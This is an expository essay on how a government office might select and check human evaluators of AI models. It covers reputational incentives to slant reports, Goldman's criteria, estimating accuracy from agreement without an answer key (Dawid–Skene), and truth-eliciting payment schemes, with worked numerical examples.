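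Red-teamers build their reputations by finding problems, so one who is already famous has some reason to try less hard. Assessment organisations that report finding no problems become known for the ones they miss. This should keep the respected organisations careful, but only if the missed problems are later discovered.

An organisation's reputation can also outlast the people who earned it. Wolitzky summarises another model, by Mailath and Samuelson, in which new firms can buy the names of old ones, and some incompetent newcomers buy excellent names and then damage their reputations. A selector impressed by an organisation's past work should ask which of the people who did it are still there.

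### Shading a report towards what people expect

Caring about reputation can make an evaluator less informative even when nobody is paying for a slanted report. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses an expert who wants only to look well informed. The expert sees private evidence and makes a report. The audience later learns the truth, compares it with the report, and revises its opinion of the expert's ability.

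Their simplest case has two possible truths and two levels of ability. In the biology office, for example, the staff might believe that 85% of models like the new one are safe. Half of all evaluators might be good, with tests that are right 80% of the time, and the other half weak, with tests that are right 60% of the time. The evaluator doesn't know which kind they are, so they expect their tests to be right 70% of the time.

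The tests point to danger. By Bayes' rule, this raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 15% to 29%, so it is still probably safe. The office initially puts the chance that the evaluator is good at 50%, and the table shows its updated estimate.

| Report | If the model proves dangerous (29% likely) | If the model proves safe (71% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 57% | 33% | 40% |
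| "Safe" | 33% | 57% | 50% |

An evaluator who cares about their reputation will report that the model is safe even after a worrying test result, and the office will miss a warning that should have nearly doubled its estimate of the danger. If the office understands this incentive, it can't learn anything from a report that the model is safe, because the evaluator would have said the same thing regardless of the test results.

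Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in this simple case the evaluator has reason to report honestly only while the audience's starting belief lies between 1 − accuracy and accuracy, here 30% and 70%. If the staff had thought 60% of such models were safe, the test result would have made the model more likely dangerous than safe, and the evaluator would have gained by reporting that it was dangerous.

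That calculation assumes the truth comes out. If it never does, the office can judge the evaluator only by how plausible the report sounds. With the same numbers, an office that takes reports at face value would put the chance that the evaluator is good at 40% after "dangerous" and 55% after "safe". Even if the staff thought only 60% of such models were safe, "safe" would still be slightly better for the evaluator's reputation, at 52% against 48%. The temptation is therefore greatest when nobody can check the judgement.

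Full honesty is even harder when the evidence can take any value on a scale. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts will then almost never report it exactly. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what the audience already expects, because an extreme report makes their evidence look poor. Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), concludes that an expert can credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. An office may therefore learn only that a risk is "higher than expected", even if the evaluator knows how much higher.

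Hiring rival experts doesn't remove the problem. In the 2006 model, experts who have independent evidence and care about their relative standing report just as each would alone. Experts may also exaggerate instead of shading their reports towards the expected answer. This can happen when they know their own ability and the audience expects them to report their considered conclusion, because able experts tend to hold more extreme views.

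*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, examined how people's reports under reputational incentives were influenced by the uncertainty of the truth and by what the people judging them believed about their honesty. Reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain, as the standard theory predicts, but the experiment also found two patterns that the theory doesn't predict.

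Ottaviani and Sørensen note that payment can restore honesty. For forecasts that will later be checked against outcomes, the office could tie part of the fee to the Brier score. For everything else, it can at least avoid telling experts what it expects. In one version of the model, nobody has a prior view, so the expert has no expectation to shade towards and reports truthfully.

### Avoiding the right verdict because it looks corrupt

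Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe a worse case, in which worry about reputation destroys the whole value of the service. Their expert is a car mechanic, and only the mechanic can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. A few mechanics are crooks who always replace the engine. An honest mechanic who happens to see several ruined engines in a row starts to look like a crook, and may give the next car a tune-up to seem honest, even if it needs a new engine.

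An evaluator who keeps clearing AI models can get into the same position. Suppose 10% of evaluators are captured, meaning they clear every model whatever the tests show. Half of all models are flawed, and honest evaluators can always tell which. The office gains 1 from a correct verdict, loses 3 from a wrong one, and gets 0 if it hires nobody. Honest evaluators value verdicts exactly as the office does. The office sees the verdicts but never learns whether they were right.

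A captured evaluator is right half the time by luck, and the office loses an average of 1 per job by hiring one. So the office should stop hiring someone once the chance that they are captured passes 50%.

| Clean reports in a row | Chance that the evaluator is captured | Office's average gain from the next job, if honest evaluators report truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | +0.80 |
| 1 | 18% | +0.64 |
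| 2 | 31% | +0.38 |
| 3 | 47% | +0.06 |
| 4 | 64% | −0.28 |

An honest evaluator who has cleared three sound models may find that the next one is sound too. If they say so, they gain 1 and never work for the office again. If they invent a flaw, they lose 3 but prove that they aren't captured, because a captured evaluator never reports a flaw. The office will then keep hiring them. If they expect more than four further jobs, each worth 1, they do better by inventing the flaw.

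The office can also work out that after three clean reports, even an honest evaluator would report a flaw regardless of the tests. The fourth report would be worthless, so the office won't commission it. The third report then determines whether the evaluator gets more work, and an honest evaluator faces the same temptation there. The same reasoning applies to the second and first reports, so the office hires nobody, even though nine in ten evaluators are honest.

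Wolitzky shows that the argument holds when the expert values a job next period at more than (u + w) / (2u + w) of a job now, where u is the gain from a correct verdict and w is the loss from a wrong one. With the office's numbers, this threshold is 0.8. This version assumes that the client always hires an expert it knows to be honest. Ely and Välimäki show that without this assumption some hiring can occur, but the gains still shrink towards zero as the expert cares more about the future.

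No real market has vanished like this, but a milder version is plausible. An evaluator who has issued many clean reports in a row has a reason to find fault, and a selector who treats criticism as proof of independence gives them another reason. Selectors can test for this by including systems known to be sound in a known-answer test and checking whether the candidate reports faults in them.

Concern for reputation can also make evaluators too lenient. An AI company that hires its own evaluators may be wary of those who call every model dangerous. An honest evaluator who has reported several real dangers in a row might then clear a flawed model to avoid looking like an alarmist.

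Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, show that the trap appears only if clients are free to hire nobody and the right action sometimes looks like what a bad expert would do. Letting clients see how earlier jobs turned out doesn't remove the trap if the information is even slightly unreliable. But the trap disappears if clients can see exactly what the expert did, including how the verdicts depended on the evidence. For the office, that means reading the test results along with the verdict.

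The trap also disappears if enough experts are incorruptible, that is, certain to be honest whatever the consequences for them. In the office's example, half would be enough. But when incorruptible and captured experts are both rare, the incorruptible ones must vastly outnumber the captured ones.

Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can also be avoided when all parties have long-run aims. A government office can, for example, commit to ten evaluations with the same evaluator, so that no single clean report ends the relationship. Limiting clients' memory is less useful. In *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, clients who see only the last few jobs avoid the losses only when their memory is so short that they never learn enough to change a decision.

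### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers have approached the selector's problem by asking what a layperson can reasonably infer about experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use to choose between them: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

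Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only specialists can check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check too. A novice usually can't follow an expert's whole argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise and warns that a polished speaker can fake it.

Levy (2024) is harsher in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, arguing that well-prepared debaters will always outshine real experts who are not also good debaters. Fluency is even weaker evidence of expertise now that evaluators can ask a language model to draft their replies. Rival AI evaluators also rarely debate each other in public about the same system, so the office would have to arrange the exchange itself.

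The parts of a report that non-experts can understand are more useful. The office's staff can see whether it names the version tested, gives the hours spent and states what the evaluators couldn't do. They can also tell, without a degree in virology, if the company released a later version than the one tested.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if they would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an evaluator calls 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe models dangerous. If a model initially has a 15% chance of being dangerous, one report of danger raises that to 29%, and a second from an equally good, independent evaluator raises it to 49%. If the second evaluator simply repeats the first one's report, the chance stays at 29%. Such agreement adds no evidence however reliable the first evaluator is,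 even if the second repeats the first one's view only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the model is dangerous.

John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent of one another until they have reason to doubt it. Goldman replied that people in one field very often share influences. Levy agrees that independence matters but doubts that a novice can assess it, because scientists properly rely on each other and only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on each other too much. AI evaluators who have read the same papers and borrowed the same tests may share errors, so the number of evaluators who support a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true.

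Goldman thinks evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to get. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but a reader would be unwise to treat the two groups of studies alike.

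People choosing AI evaluators should look for interests that could bias findings for or against a system. An evaluator may want the company's next contract, which is a reason to report favourably. Others may depend on donors or readers who worry about AI, and would lose some of that support by reporting that there is nothing to worry about. Goldman also warns of biases that a whole field shares, such as overstating its evidence to win funding. Comparing two evaluators' declarations of interest won't reveal a bias that both have.

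Goldman suspects that an expert's track record is the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only specialists can assess (esoteric) may later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). In 2001, only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone standing in the street there will be able to tell, and a novice can then check who got it right. This kind of evidence is scarce for AI evaluators because events have settled so few of their published judgements.

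### Status, credentials and measured skill

Selectors rely heavily on the remaining kind of evidence, appraisal by other experts. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. An institution that awards a degree confirms that the holder has mastered the methods and facts its own experts consider basic.

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested how well experts know each other's ability by asking them to predict how they and their peers would perform on sets of questions. The experts held consistent views of one another, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from their peers, and the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.94 across the five groups.

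If the biology office asks ten virologists to name the best person to judge a model's laboratory advice, they may well all give the same few names. Asking them is an easy way to list candidates, but their nominations are a poor basis for choosing between those candidates, and the office would do better to give everyone on the list the known-answer exam. Burgman and colleagues recommend broadly defined groups of experts, structured questions and feedback, which is another reason not to hire only the most eminent.

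Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from ordinary reasoning errors either. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from empirical evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. So although a layperson couldn't do a virologist's job, a selector shouldn't count a doctorate as evidence of careful judgement under uncertainty.

A credential is still a reasonable minimum. Someone with a doctorate in virology can probably follow a laboratory protocol, which most people can't. But even expert virologists get most of the Virology Capabilities Test wrong, so someone with a doctorate can still often be wrong on hard practical questions. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, similarly suggests that drivers look for car mechanics with current certificates, but adds that certification "alone is no guarantee of good or honest work".

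Companies such as Mercor and Surge supply AI developers with credentialed expert raters on a large scale. According to a 2026 report by the Turkish news site bianet, applicants sit a video interview with an AI avatar, and the software analyses the technical depth of their answers as well as their filler words, speed and pacing. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. People with doctorates have complained online that they can see no reason why some get in and others don't.

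A low acceptance rate shows only that many people applied for each place. If 20% of applicants are good and the interview doesn't measure skill, about 20% of those admitted will be good, whether the firm admits half the applicants or 1%. An interview that scores speech patterns is especially unlikely to show whether someone can mark written answers about virology. To support a claim of quality, the firm would have to show that the people it admitted later did better on known-answer cases than those it turned away.

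Poor working conditions can also make qualified raters less reliable. One expert told bianet that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A virologist who has to judge a long protocol in a few minutes may do little better than a student. Anyone buying ratings through such a firm should ask how long raters get per item and what happens when they need longer.

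### Whether the criteria help someone who is lost

Goldman was partly answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman meant his five sources as reasons for trust that a novice can actually have. Building on this idea, Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones without judging the science, and Johnny Brennan suggested in 2020 that people could choose better by examining how they assess experts.

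Levy accepts that people use criteria like these and that the criteria often work, but he objects that they only extend trust a person already has. To decide whether a consensus is independent, for instance, a novice must already trust somebody's account of how the field operates. Climate sceptics apply the same criteria, point to their own experts and accuse the majority of groupthink. So the criteria are least useful to people who have no idea whom to trust or already trust the wrong people, even though they need the most help. Levy would stop trying to solve the novice's problem and instead improve the sources that people trust.

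This objection applies more strongly to the public than to the biology office. Members of the public who hear METR and an AI company disagree have little to go on beyond Goldman's criteria, and whom they believe will depend on whom they already trusted. The office can plant flaws, score answers against a key and collect forecasts. It still has to trust whoever wrote and checked the key, but it can in effect turn some esoteric questions into exoteric ones without waiting for an event like Goldman's eclipse to settle them.

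### How people choose advisers when nobody tells them who was right

Experiments show how much difference such feedback makes. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments and analysed the choices of 360 people. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots or, in other experiments, dated twentieth-century events. They then received advice from a computerised adviser and could revise their answer. In the dating experiments, some participants learned the right answer after each question. Once participants had met two advisers, they could choose which to consult.

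The table gives the average share of choices that went to the first adviser named in each row.

| Pair of advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| Often agrees or seldom agrees | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Without feedback, people preferred advisers who agreed with them more often, and they could identify the more accurate adviser only in the dots task. When they had to choose between accuracy and agreement, some always chose accuracy and some always chose agreement, with no clear preference overall. With feedback, they overwhelmingly chose accuracy. The 45%, 52%, 54% and 49% figures are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The two dates groups also did not differ significantly in their preference for agreement, so the table's bottom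 row is by far the strongest evidence that feedback matters.

Choosing people who agree with you can be reasonable. If you are right more often than not, and your errors are independent of the adviser's, an accurate adviser will agree with you more often than a poor one. In the dots task, participants were right 71% of the time at first, so an adviser who was right 80% of the time agreed with them in about 63% of cases, and one who was right 60% of the time in about 54%. But this difference is small, and agreement is useless to an office whose staff have no sound opinion of their own to compare.

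An office that likes agreement is at risk if its evaluator slants reports towards what it expects, because both would be satisfied and have no reason to look further. The last of the dates experiments suggests that a little feedback may be enough to prevent this. Participants saw each adviser on only 10 or 15 questions before choosing, but the advisers differed greatly in accuracy. The accurate one was about 4 years from the truth on average, and the agreeing one about 16. Real candidates will usually differ by less, so the office will need more cases to tell them apart.

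### Reputation for a role the evaluator never had

People may also credit an evaluator with a job it was never given. METR, for example, corrected the belief that it had audited GPT-4 and Claude, and explained how small its role had been. It had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform the decision to release the models.

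OpenAI was also candid in its account of GPT-4, which METR quotes. The testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). They never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that no one could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities until the testers had worked on the final version and done their own fine-tuning. Although this information was public, people still called the work an audit.

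This kind of mistake makes reputation less effective at disciplining evaluators. If GPT-4 had caused a disaster, the public might have blamed METR for a clearance it never gave. Since no disaster followed, METR may have gained credit it didn't earn. Either way, the public would have changed its opinion of METR because of an outcome that had almost nothing to do with METR's judgement.

METR said at the time that it wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access, and its work inside Anthropic in 2026 came much closer to that. "METR tested the model" could describe either engagement, but they deserve very different weight. When a candidate tells the biology office that it has evaluated a famous model, the staff should ask which version it had, what it was allowed to do with the model, whether it could publish a bad result, and whether anyone had promised to act on one. They can ask the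 AI company the same questions and compare the answers.

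## Compare evaluators when there is no answer key

Suppose three virologists have each marked the same pieces of a model's laboratory advice as sound or unsound, and the biology office has no answer key and no time to try the procedures. The office can still compare the virologists' answers with each other. Evaluators who are usually right will usually agree, so agreement is some evidence of accuracy, as long as they don't make the same mistakes.

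### How agreement can reveal accuracy

Call the virologists A, B and C, and let p be the share of cases that one of them judges correctly. Let e = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Assume that half of the advice is unsound, that each virologist is as accurate on sound advice as on unsound advice, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely on the same case.

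Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Rearranging that gives

2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂

The office can observe the left side for every pair. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives e² for A: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So e is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C, without the office knowing any of the right answers.

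Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use this method to estimate the accuracy of crowd workers and automatic labelling rules. They point out that it does not determine the sign of e. Three people who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as A, B and C do. The office therefore has to assume that its evaluators do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for virologists judging laboratory advice, but nobody can show that it holds for people judging whether a model would enable a novice to build a working weapon.

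*StackingNet*, which applies the method to AI models, gives a version for when yes and no are not equally common among the correct answers. It replaces 2 × agreement − 1 with the covariance of the two evaluators' answers, which equals (1 − b²) × e₁ × e₂, where b is the difference between the shares of yes and no. If 95% of the advice is sound, b is 0.9 and the covariance is only 19% of what it would be with an even split, so the office would need many more cases to measure it.

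Even with balanced answers, a short test can produce an impossible accuracy estimate. On 50 cases, the agreement rates above correspond to 37, 33 and 31 matching answers. If B and C had happened to match on 28 instead of 31, the formula would put A's accuracy at 107%.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

Suppose that B and C trained in the same laboratory and learned the same wrong rules. B is still right 80% of the time and C 70%, but they are both wrong on 15% of cases, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. They therefore agree with each other 80% of the time. Their agreement with A hasn't changed.

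| Evaluator | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best evaluator now looks like the worst. The office could not detect this mistake from the figures, because some set of three accuracies will nearly always fit three agreement rates.

A fourth evaluator can expose the problem. Suppose D is 75% accurate, makes independent errors, and agrees with A on 70% of cases, with B on 65% and with C on 60%. The office can estimate A's accuracy from three trios. The trio of A, B and D and the trio of A, C and D both give 90%, but the trio of A, B and C gives 75%. These estimates conflict, so some pair must share errors.

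The agreement rates don't show which pair shares errors, though. They would be the same if B and C were independent, B were 97% accurate, and A and D shared errors. More judgements from these four people wouldn't settle the question, so the office needs outside information, such as where each of them trained or a few cases with known answers.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Real evaluators are rarely equally accurate on both kinds of case. One may miss a lot of unsound advice and another may raise many false alarms. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both kinds of error without a key. Their problem was patient records, which doctors fill in with mistakes. The algorithm works in a loop:

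1. Guess the right answer to each case, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true, and work out how often each evaluator calls unsound advice sound, and sound advice unsound. Also work out how common unsound advice is.
3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability that each piece of advice is unsound.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, so that a piece with a 70% chance of being unsound counts as 0.7 of an unsound case. Stop when the figures stop changing.

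Here is what happens to A, B and C when their errors are independent and, for simplicity, each has a single accuracy figure.

| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the majority vote | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| After one more round | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| When the figures settle | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The majority vote overstates the accuracy of B and C because their own votes help to make the majority. Later rounds gradually correct this, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

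The result can overturn a vote. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example that fits the office's case. Suppose 20% of the advice is unsound. Two evaluators call a piece unsound and a third calls it sound. The two accusers catch 75% and 65% of unsound advice, but they also accuse 40% and 30% of sound advice. The third evaluator catches 90% and accuses 20%. The weights are then

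- unsound: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- sound: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

so the chance that the advice is unsound is only 11%. Part of that comes from unsound advice being rare, but even if half of the advice were unsound, the chance would be 34%. An office that fears a missed danger much more than a wasted afternoon should still look again at a piece with an 11% chance.

The algorithm can also handle some unreliable evaluators. It gives no weight to someone who says "unsound" 90% of the time whatever the advice. Someone who is always wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, provided that the others' answers reveal the pattern. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that when too many people answer wrongly on purpose, the model can't tell which answers are true. The model also assumes that evaluators' errors are independent, so B and C's shared training would distort its results,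 as it did the formula's.

Two evaluators are too few to estimate accuracy from agreement alone, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two AI classifiers and addressed this by starting the algorithm from 400 human labels.

Dawid–Skene can also lose most of its advantage over a plain average when there are few cases. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined the scores of five AI models and compared the results with human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, Dawid–Skene's combined scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.555, against 0.521 for a plain average. With only 50 summaries at a time, the figures were 0.529 and 0.526. On a set of translations, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the average at that size. It struggles with small sets because, on a five-point scale, it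 has to estimate 25 error rates for each judge. Ahn's own method estimates five numbers per judge and scored 0.550 with 50 summaries at a time. An office with 50 cases could therefore use a simpler model, or just average, and lose little.

### Picking the people who agree most with everyone else

A selector can also skip the estimation and choose the evaluators whose answers most resemble the others'. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, measure this resemblance with decision similarity, which is a person's average percentage agreement with each of the other people.

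They prove that in yes/no tasks the more accurate of two people can expect the higher average, provided that the rest of the group is right more than half the time. The expected gap between the two averages, in a group of N, is

(difference in accuracy) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2 × average accuracy of the others − 1)

For A and C above, this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 percentage points. A 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a 6-point difference in agreement, which random variation can easily hide in a short test. If the others are right less than half the time, the last term is negative and the method picks the worst people.

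Kurvers and colleagues then tested the idea on four sets of judgements with known right answers, and used those answers only to check the method.

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation of similarity with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Spotting skin cancer in images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
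| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are much stronger than most of the evidence for credentials or reputation. When the researchers picked people for their similarity on one set of cases, those people also did better than average on other cases, and 20 to 30 decisions per person were usually enough. Good performers resembled each other, while poor performers were wrong in many different ways. The mammogram figure may be lowest because only 27 of the 155 women had cancer, so agreement depended mostly on the healthy ones. Flaws that matter in AI systems may be similarly rare.

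The method also worked for choosing groups. Trios whose members tended to agree reached better majority verdicts than other trios, which contradicts the usual advice to seek diversity. But people's errors in those datasets were only moderately correlated, and the researchers found no sign of subgroups with their own shared errors. They say that such subgroups could make the method fail. In the office's example, the average agreement rates are 70% for A, 68% for B and 64% for C when errors are independent. If B and C share errors, B's average rises to 77% and C's to 73%, while A's stays at 70%, so A comes last again.

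A worse problem for anyone looking for hidden dangers is that similarity predicted accuracy only on cases that the majority got right. On "wicked" cases, which most people get wrong, it didn't identify the people who got them right. A danger that most evaluators overlook is a wicked case, so an office that hires purely on similarity could fill its panel with people who are good at ordinary cases and leave out the one virologist who would have noticed the danger.

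This is still far better than hiring people who agree with the office's own staff, because the staff probably know less than the candidates do. Without feedback, people tend to hire those who agree with them.

### Asking the same question twice

The office can also compare an evaluator's answers over time. It shows a candidate the same cases again some months later, without saying they are repeats, and counts how often the answers change.

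Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, analysed two studies in which doctors read the same medical images twice. In one, 102 radiologists read up to 109 mammograms, with three to nine months between readings, and the typical radiologist changed 21% of their diagnoses. In the other, 13 physicians read 300 images of the lower spine, with three months between readings, and the typical physician changed 13%.

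For yes/no questions, the share of answers an evaluator changes on a second reading limits how accurate they can be. Whenever the two answers differ, one of them is wrong, so the average error rate over both readings is at least half the share of changed answers. Someone who changes 21% of their answers can't be more than 89.5% accurate on average, and someone who changes 13% can't be more than 93.5% accurate. This comparison can only rule candidates out, because a consistent evaluator can be wrong in the same way every time.

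How often an evaluator's answer changes on a second reading also depends on the case. Litvinova and colleagues found that this rate varied more between cases than between experts. Experts changed their answers most on cases that divided their colleagues, and were less confident about those cases, whether or not the majority was right. So the office should give every candidate the same repeated cases. It can also use each evaluator's changed answers as an inexpensive sign of which pieces of advice are hard to judge. When the only evidence is two conflicting answers from one person, the researchers suggest taking the more confident one, although their model predicts that this will make results worse on wicked cases, where the majority is wrong.

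Easy cases make all evaluators look consistent. In *A Mathematical Framework for Combining Decisions of Multiple Experts*, Mavandadi, Feng and colleagues (2012) showed nine malaria specialists each blood-cell image three times, rotated to different angles. The least consistent specialist changed only a little over 2% of "infected" and "uninfected" labels. But all nine agreed on just 12% of the cells that anyone had labelled infected, so a specialist could be very consistent and still disagree with colleagues. Nobody knew which cells had the parasite, so the researchers scored the specialists against an estimate based on the specialists' combined answers. The three most consistent specialists also scored best on "infected" labels, which is encouraging but partly circular.

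### Paying for honesty that nobody can check

These comparisons measure skill on the assumption that people report what they think. Two payment schemes are designed to reward honest reporting even though nobody will ever know the correct answer.

One method is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, and a prediction scores well if it is accurate.

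Suppose a large panel judges whether a model's answer is dangerous. If it is, 40% of the panel will notice a warning sign, and if it isn't, 10% will think they see one. Everyone knows these rates and starts out thinking danger and safety are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, an evaluator who sees a sign puts the chance of danger at 80% and expects 34% of the others to see one too. An evaluator who sees nothing puts the chance of danger at 40% and expects 22% of the others to see a sign.

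The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share (a geometric average). If everyone else is honest, each evaluator can expect these scores:

| The evaluator | Answers "dangerous" | Answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a warning sign | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| Saw nothing | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Both do best by telling the truth. The evaluator who saw a sign has a reason to think that signs are more common than the rest of the panel supposes, so they should expect the answer "dangerous" to be surprisingly common.

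The other scheme, peer prediction, needs only each evaluator's own answer. The office must know the rates above, which it uses to turn that answer into a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will say. An answer of "dangerous" becomes a 34% forecast that the colleague will also say "dangerous", and "safe" becomes a 22% forecast. The office then pays the evaluator according to the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better. An evaluator who saw a sign expects a score of 0.224 for honesty and 0.239 for lying, and one who saw nothing expects 0.172 and 0.186. The difference is 0.0144 in both cases, so if one Brier point is worth $10,000, honesty earns an average of $144 more per question, which may be much less than an AI company's goodwill is worth to the evaluator.

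Peer prediction fails when evaluators collude. If they all say "safe" regardless of what they see, each gets a Brier score of 0.048, far better than they would get by answering honestly. They don't need to agree on this in advance, since a shared habit of clearing models has the same effect. The truth serum holds up a little better. In the version that gives answers and predictions equal weight, the scores across the panel always add up to zero, so a panel that always says "safe", and predicts that everyone will, neither gains nor loses by it. Any outside reason to clear the model would then decide what the panel says.

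The truth serum has worked in questionnaires. In experiments for *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and people who were paid according to their scores made fewer such claims. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists anonymously about their own research. Truth-telling incentives led more of them to admit to questionable practices, and the effect was larger for practices they considered harder to defend.

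That survey suggests a use for the scheme that matters more to an office choosing evaluators than scoring verdicts. The office could ask a large group of evaluators, anonymously and with the same kind of incentive, whether a client had ever persuaded them to soften or drop a finding. It wouldn't learn who had done so, but it could estimate how common the problem is. The scheme works poorly for a panel of four virologists, because the shares giving each answer are too coarse and each person can guess who said what. It also doesn't make evaluators more competent, so if they all miss a danger, they will honestly report that there isn't one.

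### The answer that is more popular than people expect

The same two questions can also help find the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer. One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the method correctly chooses it.

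On the panel above, most evaluators say "safe" whether or not the answer is dangerous. When the answer is dangerous, 40% say so, but on average the evaluators predict that 27% will. When it is safe, 10% say "dangerous", but the average prediction is 23%. The rule gets both cases right, while a majority vote misses every dangerous answer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 48% fewer errors than the majority on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split and so gave the rule little information.

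The art questions look most like the office's problem, because they involve spotting something rare. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards the lower price, so the majority vote counted the same caution repeatedly. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% of the panel voted for it. A majority vote among AI evaluators who all know that most models turn out to be safe could easily miss an unsafe model in the same way.

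The rule can't find what nobody on the panel knows, and it is easy to manipulate if evaluators aren't paid for accurate predictions. Suppose four of ten evaluators say "dangerous" and the panel predicts, on average, that 27% will. If two of the six who said "safe" dishonestly predict that everyone will say "dangerous", the average rises to 42%. That is more than the 40% who said "dangerous", so the verdict changes from "dangerous" to "safe", although no votes have changed. Prelec and colleagues recommend adding the truth serum's payments to discourage this. The office should at least read the individual predictions before using the average.

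### How AI projects used these methods in 2026

People who label data for AI now use such methods routinely, and their projects show how the methods go wrong. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had about 2,500 crowd workers and six AI models judge how long a tweet's author would stay in a city. They assessed the workers with MACE, a relative of Dawid–Skene that estimates competence without an answer key. They repeatedly removed the labels of the worker with the lowest estimated competence until agreement in each batch reached a set level. They also dropped the two AI models that agreed least with the others.

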